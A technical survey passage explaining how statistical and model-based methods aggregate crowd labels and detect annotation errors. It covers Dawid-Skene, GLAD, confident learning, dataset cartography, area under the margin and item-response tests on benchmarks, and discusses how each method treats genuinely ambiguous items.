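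The other half of the round goes back to the posts. For each possible true label, it multiplies the label's overall frequency by the probability of each annotator's response. For the two posts in the last row, this gives

offensive: 0.22 × 1 × 1 × 0.091 = 0.020

not offensive: 0.78 × 0.192 × 0.192 × 1 = 0.029

The probability that these posts are offensive is therefore 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.029), or about 41%, although two of the three annotators said they were. No other post changes. Each further round recalculates the matrices from the latest probabilities, and the 41% falls to 20%, then 10%, then towards zero.

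The result makes sense if the annotators work independently. A and B each mark about a fifth of harmless posts as offensive, so by coincidence they should both mark about three in every 78 harmless posts, and the table contains two such posts. But if A and B grew up in the same town and recognised a local insult that C had never heard, their agreement was not a coincidence, and the procedure has rejected the correct label. The procedure can't detect this error because it assumes that the annotators are independent.

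Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, used the model to infer which dictionary sense a word had in each sentence from the labels of up to 25 crowdworkers. Most of the resulting labels had a high estimated probability of being correct, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. An annotator's answers cancel out of the calculation if they have nothing to do with the true label, and a biased annotator's answers are still informative once the bias is known.

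However, these probabilities assume that each item has one true label, so they are not evidence against a valid minority reading. If all ten annotators of the post at the start of this section are right 90% of the time, and the two labels are equally common, the odds in favour of "not offensive" are 9⁸, or 43 million to one. The lone annotator's label could come out as more probable only if that annotator were nearly always right and the others were much less reliable.

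### Adding difficulty

Dawid and Skene's model gives an annotator the same error rates on every item with the same true label. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, let the error rate depend on the item too. Their model, GLAD, gives each labeller i an ability α and each image j a difficulty 1/β, and sets the probability of a correct label at

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_i β_j))

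A labeller with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% of the time on a much harder image with a β of 0.1. Even the best labeller is right only half the time on an image of infinite difficulty, which Whitehill and colleagues describe as "very ambiguous". This resembles the easy-hard model, in which annotators toss coins on hard items, except that in GLAD the image still has a correct label.

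In one simulation, 50 labellers judged 1,000 images, half of them hard. Everyone was right about the easy images. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad labellers 54%. Majority voting got 11.2% of the images wrong, Dawid and Skene's model 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. (The paper reports 25 good labellers for every bad one, but majority voting would then have made almost no errors, so the ratio was presumably the reverse.) A model that ignores difficulty averages each labeller's accuracy over easy and hard images, which makes the bad labellers look 77% accurate. It therefore gives too much weight to their votes on hard images, which are close to random.

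GLAD also did better on real labels. Crowdworkers judged whether 160 photographs showed smiles of enjoyment or social smiles, which differ in the movement of a muscle around the eyes. GLAD matched the verdicts of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority voting.

A labeller's ability can be negative, which means that they tend to give the opposite of the true label, "either maliciously or because of a consistent misunderstanding". GLAD reverses such labels. This catches consistent mistakes that asking the same person twice would miss, provided that the other labellers don't share them. But on a task with two labels, GLAD can't distinguish somebody who sincerely disagrees with the majority about most items from somebody who has swapped the two buttons.

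Later models are more flexible but still assume that each item has one true label. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) infers a consensus category for each item. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that Meta uses to measure how much content breaks its rules. Meta's items rarely have more than three labels, too few to estimate difficulty, so the model also uses a score from an automatic classifier and lets each reviewer's accuracy vary with that score. Assuming one true label is easier to defend here than for offensiveness in general, because the reviewers are applying Meta's rules.

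### How a minority comes to look unreliable

Suppose a fifth of the annotators belong to a group that sees 30% of the posts differently from everyone else, and nobody ever makes a mistake. A model that assumes each item has one true label will mostly infer the majority's label. It will estimate that the majority is 100% accurate and the minority 70% accurate, and will give the minority's labels less weight on every post, including those the two groups see the same way. If a project dismissed the least accurate annotators by these estimates, it would lose the whole minority group.

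*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) fitted Dawid and Skene's model to two sets of safety ratings in which dozens of people had rated each item. The model estimated that raters recognised unsafe items 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61%. The low rates for safe items seem more likely to reflect differences of opinion than many raters doing barely better than chance. Many items probably strike some people as safe and others as unsafe, which the model can represent only as error.

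*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) replaces the single truth with one truth per group of annotators. The model requires each annotator's group, such as their age band or gender. It assumes that an annotator either gives their group's true label or "spams", a term that covers any departure from that label, including honest mistakes. If one annotator labels a post "offensive" and nine do not, the result depends on who else from that annotator's group labelled it. If nobody else did, and the annotator has a good record, the model estimates that the group's true label is "offensive". If three of the nine belong to the same group, the model treats the "offensive" label as spam.

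Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew each group's true opinions. There were 150 annotators, a fifth of them in the minority, and each item had five labels. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three related models got worse at recovering the minority's opinions as the groups disagreed about more items. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's opinions and lost little accuracy on the majority's. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model that assumes each item has one correct label.

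The opinions of small groups are still hard to estimate accurately. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's opinions when the minority made up 30% of the annotators, but even 15 labels were not enough when it made up 10%. With five labels per item, about 59% of items would have no label from a 10% minority.

On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on raw labels or majority votes, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues read the offensiveness data and found disagreements over questions such as whether an encouraging remark is offensive if it contains a swear word. People of the same age, race and gender can easily differ about that, and NUTMEG would then treat the less common answer within each group as spam, because it preserves a minority view only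 if the minority corresponds to one of the groups it was given.

Another approach needs no groups, but limits the form that errors can take. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) assumes that every item has its own distribution of valid labels, p. With probability 1 − ε an annotator draws a label from that distribution, and with probability ε they pick one blindly. The model deliberately leaves out confusion matrices because they could absorb real ambiguity. If blind picks are equally likely to land on either of two labels, the share of "offensive" labels in the opening example should be

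0.10 = (1 − ε)p + ε/2

With no blind picks, 10% of valid readings are "offensive". This falls to 5.6% if ε is 0.1 and to zero if ε is 0.2. The model can estimate ε because annotators label overlapping sets of items, and those who pick blindly will give unlikely labels across items, but so will an annotator with consistently unusual views. The model also cannot represent an error that many people share, such as mistaking a sidewinder for a horned viper, and will count it as a valid reading.

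### A truth for each annotator

Chew and colleagues take the idea of several truths to its limit by allowing one for each annotator. They start from a method that survey researchers and psychologists use to separate a person's true answer from errors of measurement. In the version with a shared truth, annotator i's tendency to label item j correctly on occasion t is a sum of four terms:

Y*_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

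Here μ_j stands for the item's true label and β_j for its difficulty, which affects every annotator. The term ρ_i represents the annotator's lasting tendencies. For example, someone without medical knowledge may repeatedly reject the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can make fractures more likely. Momentary noise, σ_ijt, covers lapses caused by tiredness or distraction. A higher sum makes the correct label more likely.

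The other version replaces μ_j with a personal truth, μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is a lasting difference in how annotator i understands item j. Two people may consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each may be right by their own standard. An annotator can still make an error in this version by giving a label that doesn't match their own view.

When one annotator disagrees with all the others, the cause may therefore be a large δ or a momentary lapse, σ. The two can't be separated if each annotator labels each item only once. Repeated labels would separate them, because δ stays the same each time and σ changes. Instead of repeated labels, Chew and colleagues used Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, in which four annotators judged everyone's explanations, including their own.

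Chew and colleagues treated the label whose explanations received the most approvals as the shared truth. Annotators departed from this consensus far more often on ambiguous pairs than on other pairs (odds ratio 9.05), but they later rejected their own labels less often (odds ratio 0.68). A typical annotator departed from the consensus on about 35% of ambiguous pairs and 6% of other pairs, and later rejected about 6% of their own labels on ambiguous pairs and 8% on other pairs. The researchers conclude that people find their own decisions on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagree.

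However, the way they identified ambiguous pairs partly explains the rise and can also produce the fall. A pair counts as ambiguous if annotators approved explanations for more than one label. Suppose three people choose neutral, one chooses contradiction, and only that last person might approve the explanation for contradiction. If that person approves it, the pair counts as ambiguous and they have made no error by their own standard. If they reject it, the pair counts as unambiguous and contains a self-declared error. Rejected labels will therefore tend to collect in the unambiguous pairs, whatever people think about ambiguity. Chew and colleagues say that the variable describes where errors cluster but doesn't explain them. Text features, such as sentence length and shared words, predicted almost nothing.

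The evidence for momentary noise is also thin. The two "trials" behind it are two ways of coding the same label as right or wrong, not two occasions on which someone labelled the same item. One of the codings counts a label that departs from the consensus as correct if the annotator rejects the explanation. A difference between the codings is therefore not evidence of tiredness or distraction.

### Do the annotators have separate truths?

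To find out whether the task has a shared truth or personal ones, Chew and colleagues modelled the chance that a given judge approves a given labeller's explanation. The model estimates how much this chance varies with four things:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Variance | What a large value would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.08 | 1.16 | Some people approve explanations more readily than others |
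| Item | 0.97 | 0.94 | Explanations for some sentence pairs win less approval from everyone |
| Labeller-judge pair | 0.48 | 0.23 | Some people particularly favour certain people's explanations |
| Labeller | 0.13 | 0.02 | Some people's explanations win more approval from everyone |

They conclude that personal truths describe the task better, but the results match neither of the patterns they had predicted. Under personal truths, the variances for labellers and for labeller-judge pairs should both be far larger than the variance for items, but they are 0.02 and 0.23, against 0.94 for items. Under a shared truth, the variance for items should be far larger than all the others. It is far larger than the variances for labellers and pairs, but not the variance for judges.

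The case for personal truths therefore depends mostly on the variation between judges, which differences in strictness could explain. Two judges can understand the sentences in the same way and rank every explanation in the same order, yet differ in how good an explanation must be before they answer "yes". Strictness could also explain why the rate at which annotators rejected their own labels varied so much between annotators (a standard deviation of 1.19, against 0.05 between items), because the same four people were the judges there too. When error meant departing from the consensus, the variation was larger between items (0.74) than between annotators (0.30).

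The variation between labeller-judge pairs is more relevant, since it could show that some annotators think alike. But four of the 16 pairs are people judging their own explanations, and if people favour their own explanations, that alone would produce some of the variation. The pair term may also miss personal truths. In this framework, a personal truth belongs to one annotator and one item, whereas the pair term measures whether one person generally favours another's explanations across all 500 items. Annotators who side with different people on different items could have many personal truths that the term would not detect.

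Four annotators are also too few to measure how much annotators in general differ. Even if their leanings were known exactly, the usual 95% interval for the standard deviation among all possible annotators would run from about 0.6 to 4.

Chew and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including that a small design can mix up the components and that they studied only one task. They also warn that two annotators may agree consistently because they share a shortcut, such as relying on repeated words, or had the same training. They say their method provides evidence of legitimate variation but doesn't prove it, and they expect most tasks to combine shared difficulty with personal interpretation. That mixed description fits their figures better than their conclusion does.

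### When the annotator is a language model

A language model's label can differ from the gold label because the model is bad at the task or because the task is unclear. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* estimates how much each contributes by having people do the same tasks. Two graduate students in education labelled small samples from four tasks with ordered categories, such as rating the grammar of learners' sentences on a four-level scale. They had not helped create the gold labels, and they followed the same instructions as the models. The method treats their errors as a sign of how unclear the task is.

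If people depart from the gold label at a rate h and the model at a rate m, the method divides the model's errors as follows:

errors inherent in the task = m × h / (h + m)

errors specific to the model = m × m / (h + m)

It does this separately for labels one level away from the gold label and labels further away. If the human error rate is 20% and the model error rate is 30%, the task accounts for 12 percentage points of the model's error rate and the model itself for 18.

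The study compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 made fewer errors on all four tasks, and nearly all of the improvement was in model-specific errors. The error inherent in the task changed by less than one percentage point between models, and hardly changed with different prompts. The study cites this stability as support for the method and suggests using the inherent error to predict how far better prompts could improve a model.

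But the formula itself produces much of that stability. If the model's error rate in the example falls from 30% to 20%, the inherent part falls by only 2 points, from 12 to 10, and the model-specific part falls by 8. As long as the model makes at least as many errors as the people, the inherent part can account for no more than a quarter of any small improvement, whatever caused the errors. A model that made no errors would have no inherent errors, so the inherent part can't be a limit on what models can achieve. The formula also gives an odd result when the people and the model both have an error rate of 20%, because it attributes half of the model's errors to the model itself even though the model is no worse than the people.

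Better evidence supports the idea that the students' errors reflect unclear tasks. After labelling, the students ranked the tasks by how blurred the categories seemed, and their rankings matched their errors. To reduce slips, the researchers chose people with relevant experience, set no time limit and gave them 20 items at a time. Some slips must remain, though, and the method counts them as task ambiguity. The samples are also small, with 20 items per task in the main results. An error rate of 20% in 40 judgements has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

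The formula also uses only overall error rates, so it would give the same answer if the people and the model had failed on different items. A more direct test would check whether they got the same items wrong. If they did, those items are probably hard or have wrong gold labels, and an expert could reread them to find out which.

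## How error detection methods find suspicious labels

Dawid and Skene's model and its successors need several labels per item and a record of who gave each one. A finished dataset usually comes with only one gold label per item, no record of who gave it, and no corrected copy. Klie and colleagues take this as the standard setting for annotation error detection. Their survey groups methods by the evidence used to detect errors, and they reimplemented 18 of them, half flaggers and half scorers.

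A flagger marks each label as suspicious or not, which gives an inspector a definite list to check but doesn't show which labels on it are the worst. A scorer gives each label a number, so the inspector can sort the labels and start with the most suspicious. Somebody then has to choose where to stop, for example at a score of 80%.

Two hard cases are useful for comparing the methods. Suppose a corrected version of CoNLL-2003 labels "William Hill", the betting company with a man's name, as an organisation, which is right but looks wrong. Suppose also that a corpus tags "visiting" in "They were visiting relatives" as a verb, one of its two valid tags. An ideal detector would flag an error such as "Durban, person" but neither of these labels. Klie and colleagues, however, say it is useful to flag ambiguous items, because they deserve a second look anyway. They leave it to later work to measure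 how well the methods find such items.

### The same words with different labels

The first family of methods compares a dataset with itself. Dickinson and Meurers (2003), in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, searched a corpus for repeated stretches of text in which a word's tag differs between occurrences. Such a word may have two uses, as "can" does in "I can play the piano" and "a can of beer", or one of its tags may be a mistake. The more of the surrounding text is identical, the less likely the word's use is to have changed.

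Suppose a corpus contains these two invented sentences, and "off" has the tag "preposition" in the first and "particle" in the second:

- It hopes to ward off a hostile takeover bid.
- They tried to ward off a hostile takeover attempt.

The program starts with single words that have more than one tag, in this example "off". It adds the next word on the left or right and checks whether the longer string still occurs twice with different tags. "Ward off" and "off a" both do, so it keeps extending them until it reaches "to ward off a hostile takeover", because any longer string occurs only once. In the real example, from the Wall Street Journal articles that Dickinson and Meurers searched, the two passages that tag "off" differently share 12 words. The longest repeated stretch has 224 words, ten of which have conflicting tags.

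Two rules of thumb then separate errors from real differences in use. The first is to count a conflict as an error if it falls inside a long shared stretch, and six words worked well as a minimum length for this corpus. The second is to exclude conflicts at the edge of the stretch, because the word that settles the tag may lie just outside. For example, "joined" is the first word of a shared stretch of 37 words. It is a participle in one place, where the word before it is "has", and a simple past tense in the other. Of the 59 real differences in use that Dickinson and Meurers found in stretches of six words or more, 57 were at the edge.

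These rules prevent false alarms for words whose tag becomes clear from the wider context, but not for "visiting". If "They were visiting relatives" appears twice in identical surroundings with two different tags, the program reports an error although both tags are valid. The report is still useful to a team that wants consistent labels. In 140 cases, Dickinson and Meurers were sure that the tags should match but couldn't tell from Santorini's guidelines which one was right. For example, "Brothers" in "Salomon Brothers" is tagged as a singular proper noun 42 times and as a plural one 30 times.

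Like Plank and colleagues' search for conflicting tags, the method misses hard cases and mistakes that are labelled the same way throughout a corpus. It also needs repeated text, so it is of little use for film reviews, which are nearly all different.

A simpler scorer ignores context and rates each word or phrase by the entropy of its label counts, which is zero if the labels are all the same and highest if they are evenly divided. A phrase with 99 "location" labels and one "person" label has an entropy of 0.08 bits, while a phrase with 50 of each has 1 bit. The evenly divided phrase gets the higher score even though it looks more like a phrase with two uses, and the single "person" label looks more like a mistake.

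### Predictions that contradict the label

The simplest method that uses a trained model is retagging, which flags every label that differs from a cross-validated prediction. This works when most labels are right. A model trained on hundreds of cities in similar sentences will predict "location" for Durban, even if the annotator chose a different label.

Retagging makes no distinction between a confident prediction and a narrow one. Other methods use the model's probabilities, and it matters a great deal which ones. Here are some invented figures for the three examples:

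| Item and given label | Model's top two labels | Probability of the given label | Gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Durban", person | Location 97%, person 2% | 2% | 95 points |
| "William Hill", organisation | Person 90%, organisation 8% | 8% | 82 points |
| "visiting", verb | Adjective 52%, verb 47% | 47% | 5 points |

Retagging flags all three. Scoring by the probability of the given label, which Klie and colleagues call classification uncertainty, ranks "Durban" first and "visiting" last. This makes an ambiguous item less likely to be flagged, as long as the model divides its probability between the valid labels. Neural networks are often overconfident, though, and might give "adjective" 95% instead of 52%. Calibration can adjust the probabilities to match how often the model is right.

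A second scorer, prediction margin, rates an item as more suspicious the smaller the gap between its two most probable labels. It puts "visiting" first and the real error last because the margin doesn't depend on the given label, so correcting the label on "Durban" wouldn't change its score. Dropout uncertainty has the same weakness. It runs an item through the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the probabilities vary. Both methods seem better suited to finding hard items than wrong labels.

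None of these methods is designed to avoid flagging correct but unusual labels, such as "organisation" for "William Hill". The model gives that label a low probability because most names of that form belong to people. A low probability can mean that the label is wrong or that the model hasn't learned the exception.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start from the same cross-validated probabilities but set a separate standard for each class. A class's threshold is the average probability that the model gives it on the items that carry its label:

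t_j = the mean of p_j(x) over all items x with the given label j

Here p_j(x) is the model's probability that item x belongs to class j. The method takes an item's likely label to be the class whose threshold the item reaches. If it reaches several thresholds, the most probable of those classes wins, and if it reaches none, the item has no likely label. Here is the calculation for eight invented comments:

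| Comment | Given label | P(offensive) | P(not offensive) | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offensive | 0.95 | 0.05 | Offensive |
| 2 | Offensive | 0.90 | 0.10 | Offensive |
| 3 | Offensive | 0.85 | 0.15 | Offensive |
| 4 | Offensive | 0.10 | 0.90 | Not offensive |
| 5 | Not offensive | 0.05 | 0.95 | Not offensive |
| 6 | Not offensive | 0.10 | 0.90 | Not offensive |
| 7 | Not offensive | 0.20 | 0.80 | Not offensive |
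| 8 | Not offensive | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |

The threshold for "offensive" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.70. For "not offensive" it is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.45) / 4 = 0.775. Comment 8 reaches neither. Counting the other seven gives a matrix C, which Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint:

| | Likely offensive | Likely not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Given "offensive"** | 3 | 1 |
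| **Given "not offensive"** | 0 | 3 |

The next step turns the counts into an estimate of how often each pair of given label i and true label j occurs in the whole dataset. It divides each count by its row total and multiplies by the share of all items that carry the row's label:

Q_ij = (C_ij / total of row i) × (number of items with given label i / number of all items)

This gives 1/4 × 4/8 = 0.125 for comments labelled "offensive" that are likely not offensive. The other three values are 0.375, 0 and 0.5. The method therefore estimates that one label in eight is wrong. By default, it flags every item whose likely label differs from its given label, which here is only comment 4.

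Retagging would also have flagged comment 8, because "offensive" is slightly more probable. Confident learning does not flag it, because 0.55 is well below 0.70. Northcutt and colleagues say this property guards against pure noise and items that belong to none of the classes, but it also protects hard items. Klie and colleagues describe the rule as flagging any label whose own probability falls below its threshold. Under that version, the method would flag comment 8 and no longer protect hard items.

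Even the original version gives only partial protection. Dividing by the row total brings comment 8 back into the estimate, because it assumes that errors are equally common among counted and uncounted items. Some variants use this estimate to decide how many labels to remove from each class, then remove the least probable ones. In a larger dataset, the removed labels could include those of items like comment 8.

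The thresholds also depend on how confident the model usually is. This helps when the model overrates one class, because that class's threshold rises too. But in a dataset full of hard comments like "Whatever you say, boss", the model might typically give the recorded label a probability of only 0.55. The thresholds would then be about 0.55, and a probability of 0.56 for the other label would be enough to flag a comment, so hard items are easiest to flag in the datasets that contain the most of them.

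Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels under certain conditions. One is that errors in the model's probabilities never move a probability across its threshold. In their example, a photograph of a dog has the label "fox", and the threshold for "dog" is 0.8. If the ideal probability of "dog" is 0.9, the model's figure can be almost 0.1 too low without changing the result. Another condition is that every item has one true label, and the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a leopard can be more likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar than as a bathtub, but a blurred photograph of a leopard is no more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

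The proof assumes that each item has only one valid label, but some items in real datasets have two. In ImageNet, confident learning estimated that 645 photographs of missiles were wrongly labelled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the label is true, if less specific. Northcutt and colleagues present this as a discovery about overlapping categories, which seems right. The method's flags also differ from human judgements of uncertainty. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the errors that confident learning finds in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and those that people recognise.

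### Labels that a model is slow to learn

A neural network usually goes through its training data several times, and each pass is called an epoch. It learns common patterns early and memorises exceptions late, so its behaviour during training can reveal which labels don't fit. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability p_e that the model gives to an item's recorded label after each of E epochs. They then calculate two numbers:

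confidence: μ = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_E) / E

variability: σ = √( [(p_1 − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E )

Plotting every item by these numbers produces what they call a data map. It has three regions, which these invented items illustrate:

| Region | Probability of the given label over four epochs | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Ambiguous | 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
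| Hard to learn | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

"Ambiguous" here means that the model's confidence in an item's label varied during training, not that the item has two valid labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that wrong labels would collect in the hard-to-learn region. To test this, they took WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a blank that one of two names or nouns should fill, and reversed 1% of its labels, choosing them from the easy region, where the original labels were probably right. After retraining, the model's confidence was much lower on the reversed items. This shows that clear errors get low confidence, but it doesn't show that most low-confidence items are errors.

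Their own examples show that errors and hard cases can fall in the same region. In one hard-to-learn item, Amy's handwriting was meticulous and Cynthia's was often sloppy, and the question is who was careless. The recorded answer is Amy, which is plainly wrong. In another, Aaron can hit the snooze button a lot and Samuel can't, and the question is who has to be at work at 10 am. The recorded answer is Aaron, but Samuel is equally plausible. The ambiguous region also contains a clear error, where the recorded answer is that Kayla was in an exclusive relationship, although she dated many more people at once than Betty.

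Low confidence also tends to go with human disagreement, as it did on pairs from the Stanford NLI corpus that had several votes. On those pairs, variability added little further information about disagreement. So a data map can't reliably separate items that people find hard from items with wrong labels. When Swayamdipta and colleagues checked suspected errors by hand, they counted mislabelled and ambiguous items together.

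Weber-Genzel and colleagues adapted the method to items with several labels. Their model gives each label its own probability, so "entailment" and "neutral" can both be high for the same sentence pair. A second valid label then doesn't have to lower the score of the first, so valid labels on ambiguous items are less likely to be flagged as errors. They also tried metadata archaeology, which records how a label's probability changes over the epochs and finds the 20 most similar records among labels already known to be right or wrong. The label's score is the share of those 20 that are errors. This requires labels that people have already checked, which a new user of a finished dataset doesn't have.

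Two older methods change the order of training. One starts with easy items and gradually adds harder ones, while the other, like a flash-card system, shows the model difficult items more often. Both rank items by how hard they were to learn and treat difficulty as a sign of error, so they can flag a hard item even when its label is correct.

### Rare dogs and mislabelled birds

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, try to protect at least some difficult items. They work with logits, the raw scores that a network gives each class before it converts them to probabilities. At each epoch, the margin is the logit of the given label minus the highest logit of any other label. The area under the margin, or AUM, is the average margin over all T epochs:

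AUM = (M_1 + M_2 + … + M_T) / T

If a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog", training on it raises the network's "dog" score for that photograph, but training on many correctly labelled birds raises the "bird" score. For most of the training, the "bird" score is higher. A photograph of an uncommon breed of dog is also slow to learn, but it doesn't closely resemble the photographs of any other class, so training on them doesn't raise a competing score as strongly. If the dog's margins over four epochs are −1, 0, 2 and 3, its AUM is 1. If the mislabelled bird's margins are −4, −4, −3 and −1, its AUM is −3.

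The method therefore avoids flagging items that are merely unusual, which some other methods would flag because the network gives them a low probability early in training. It can still flag items that look like members of another class. "William Hill, organisation" would probably get a negative AUM, because the network learns to predict "person" from hundreds of people's names. An image with two valid labels also always has a competing class. Pleiss and colleagues show the images with the lowest AUM in ImageNet and in a set of handwritten digits, and describe some as clearly mislabelled and others as inherently ambiguous. They wanted to find both kinds because they aimed to remove whatever harms training.

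A cut-off of zero would not work on every dataset. In a version of CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with 40% of its labels changed at random, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues find a cut-off by deliberately mislabelling some images. They assign about as many images as an average class contains to a made-up extra class. The network can learn these labels only by memorising them, so their margins resemble those of real errors. The method then flags any remaining image whose AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of the AUMs in the made-up class.

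Training stops early, before the network has memorised the difficult images. A second run with different planted images is needed to check those that the first run had moved. The procedure gives a threshold suited to each dataset without any clean data. However, because the planted labels represent errors, it doesn't measure what a correctly labelled but confusing image looks like.

### Neighbours and committees

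Another family of methods represents each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that items with similar meanings lie close together. One scorer measures how far each item lies from the centre of the class it is labelled with. It will catch "Durban, person" if Durban lies among the cities. It will also give high scores to correctly labelled but untypical items, such as an unusually worded complaint in a collection of customer messages. This scorer may handle "William Hill" better than a method that relies on the name alone, because the embedding also reflects the surrounding words. A sentence about betting odds may place the name near other companies.

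A second scorer calculates the entropy of the labels of an item's nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. In Klie and colleagues' description, high entropy suggests an error. But if all of Durban's neighbours are labelled "location", the entropy is zero and the label "person" on Durban does not look suspicious, unless the calculation includes Durban's own label. Items on the border between two classes, where hard cases are common, will get the highest scores.

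Ensemble methods compare the predictions of several models. One team ranked the labels in a dataset of relations between people, places and organisations by how many of 49 models disagreed with them. Another team, working on sentiment, flagged a label only if all three of its models disagreed with it. Reiss et al. trained 17 simple models, each on a different random compression of the same embeddings, used them to find suspicious name labels in CoNLL-2003, and then corrected those labels by hand.

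Flagging a label only when all the models disagree with it avoids flagging many ambiguous items, since some models will probably choose "verb" for "visiting" and others "adjective". It is less likely to avoid flagging "William Hill", because models trained on the same names are likely to make the same mistake. The number of models that disagree with a label can therefore exaggerate the evidence against it.

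Scorers can also be combined. In a Borda count, each scorer ranks all N labels, and the most suspicious label gets N points, the next gets N − 1, and so on. The labels are then ranked by total points. If most of the scorers rank difficult examples as more suspicious, the combined ranking will too.

### Questions that strong models fail

Item response theory, which psychologists developed to evaluate exams, offers a way to tell difficulty from error. A question that strong candidates usually get right and weak ones don't is merely hard, but if weak candidates do better on it than strong ones, the recorded answer may be wrong.

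Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to language models. They begin with the common practice of summarising a model's results on a benchmark by its average score. If that score captures everything the results reveal about a model's ability, the chance that model i answers question j correctly must take a form called the Rasch model:

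P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − z_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's ability and z_j is the question's difficulty. Whatever the difficulty, a more able model always has a better chance. It follows that success on any one question should go with a higher total score and with success on other questions. A negative correlation breaks this pattern. Here is an invented example with six models:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Correlation with score |
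|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall score** | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | |
| **Hard question** | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.65 |
| **Question with a wrong answer key** | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | −0.88 |

Retagging with models B to F would produce five votes against the answer to the hard question, but the correlation shows that the question is sound. If only the best systems identify William Hill as a betting company, the label "organisation" also passes the correlation test.

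Truong and colleagues use three versions of the test. The first measures the correlation between a question and the total score, as in the table. The second estimates the correlation between each pair of questions, assuming that right and wrong answers fall on either side of a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale, and averages the results for each question. The third compares a question's links to the others with what chance would produce. For their main review, they use the average over pairs to choose 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks for experts to inspect.

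Some of the flagged questions show how a weaker model can outscore a stronger one. In a Thai exam, the correct answer was seven nouns, but text-recognition software had apparently turned the Thai numeral for seven into a three. In a safety test written in slang, a prompt asked for a story about a "bird", meaning a woman, who was a technology entrepreneur. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher. Truong and colleagues count such ambiguous questions as invalid, along with questions that have wrong answer keys or faulty automatic grading. So the method avoids flagging difficult questions but can still flag ambiguous ones, at least when stronger models follow a reading that the key doesn't record.

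The test also misses some errors. If the answer key is wrong and every model gives the true answer, all of them are marked wrong, so their scores on that question don't vary and no correlation can be computed. Models from the same few companies may also share misconceptions, so Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

The assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability can also fail. They show that when a benchmark tests several skills, a valid question can correlate negatively with the other questions if it rewards sufficiently different skills. For example, a question that rewards caution might look faulty in a benchmark that mostly rewards direct answers.

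In Klie and colleagues' version of the method, the candidates are models trained on the dataset itself. This creates a further risk that the method will overestimate the ability of a model that has learned the annotators' repeated mistakes, because it counts those mistakes as correct answers.

### Rules about impossible labels

Hand-written rules can catch labels that no reading would support. For example, some grammatical categories have only a few members. English has a short list of determiners, such as "the" and "this", so a program can report any word tagged as a determiner that isn't on the list. Dickinson and Meurers used this method to find 50 such words in the newspaper corpus, including "them". Other researchers have listed sequences of tags that a language's grammar rules out.

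Checking labels against rules is the approach least likely to flag genuine hard cases. The rules would allow "visiting" to be labelled as a verb or an adjective, but not as a determiner. The drawback is that rules miss most errors, because most wrong labels would be correct in another context. No list of rules would exclude "person" for Durban, because a person could have that name. Rules also have to be written for a particular language, task and set of labels, which is why Klie and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

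### Language models that relabel the data

A large language model can label items without training on the dataset, so it can't learn the dataset's mistakes as a retagging model can. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four language models judge whether one text was consistent with another, using four differently worded prompts. They averaged the probabilities and flagged a label only if the average strongly favoured a different one. In one item, the source text called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016, and the generated text was "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labelled the generated text inconsistent, but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 98%, and experts agreed with the models.

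This procedure avoids flagging hard items in two ways. If different models or prompts give different answers, the average stays near the middle and the label isn't flagged. On five-point scales, Nahum and colleagues also ignore one-point differences, so a 4 in place of a 5 never counts as an error. "William Hill, organisation" should also avoid being flagged if the company appeared in the models' training data.

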